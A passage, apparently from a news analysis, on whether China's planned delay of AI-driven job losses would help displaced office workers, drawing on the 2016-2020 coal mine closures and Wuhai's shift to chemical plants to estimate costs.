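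Delay helps if displaced workers can find other work. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told *Beijing Daily* that the October plan was meant to guard against a huge short-term shock. If the technology advanced gradually, Zhang said, workers could adapt by changing industries and learning new skills.

The best precedent is the closure of coal mines between 2016 and 2020. The central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced miners, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, officials attracted chemical plants, which by 2020 employed more people than coal did.

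At the same rate, supporting 10 million displaced office workers would cost the central government about 770 billion yuan, or roughly 0.5% of a year's GDP. China could afford that, although many local governments are too deep in debt to match it. It would be harder to find an industry to do what Wuhai's chemical plants did. A few years' delay would help if new kinds of work appeared in the meantime, as they did for most of the people who left China's farms. If AGI arrived first and could do the new work too, the delay would give people a few more years of wages but no job to move to afterwards.
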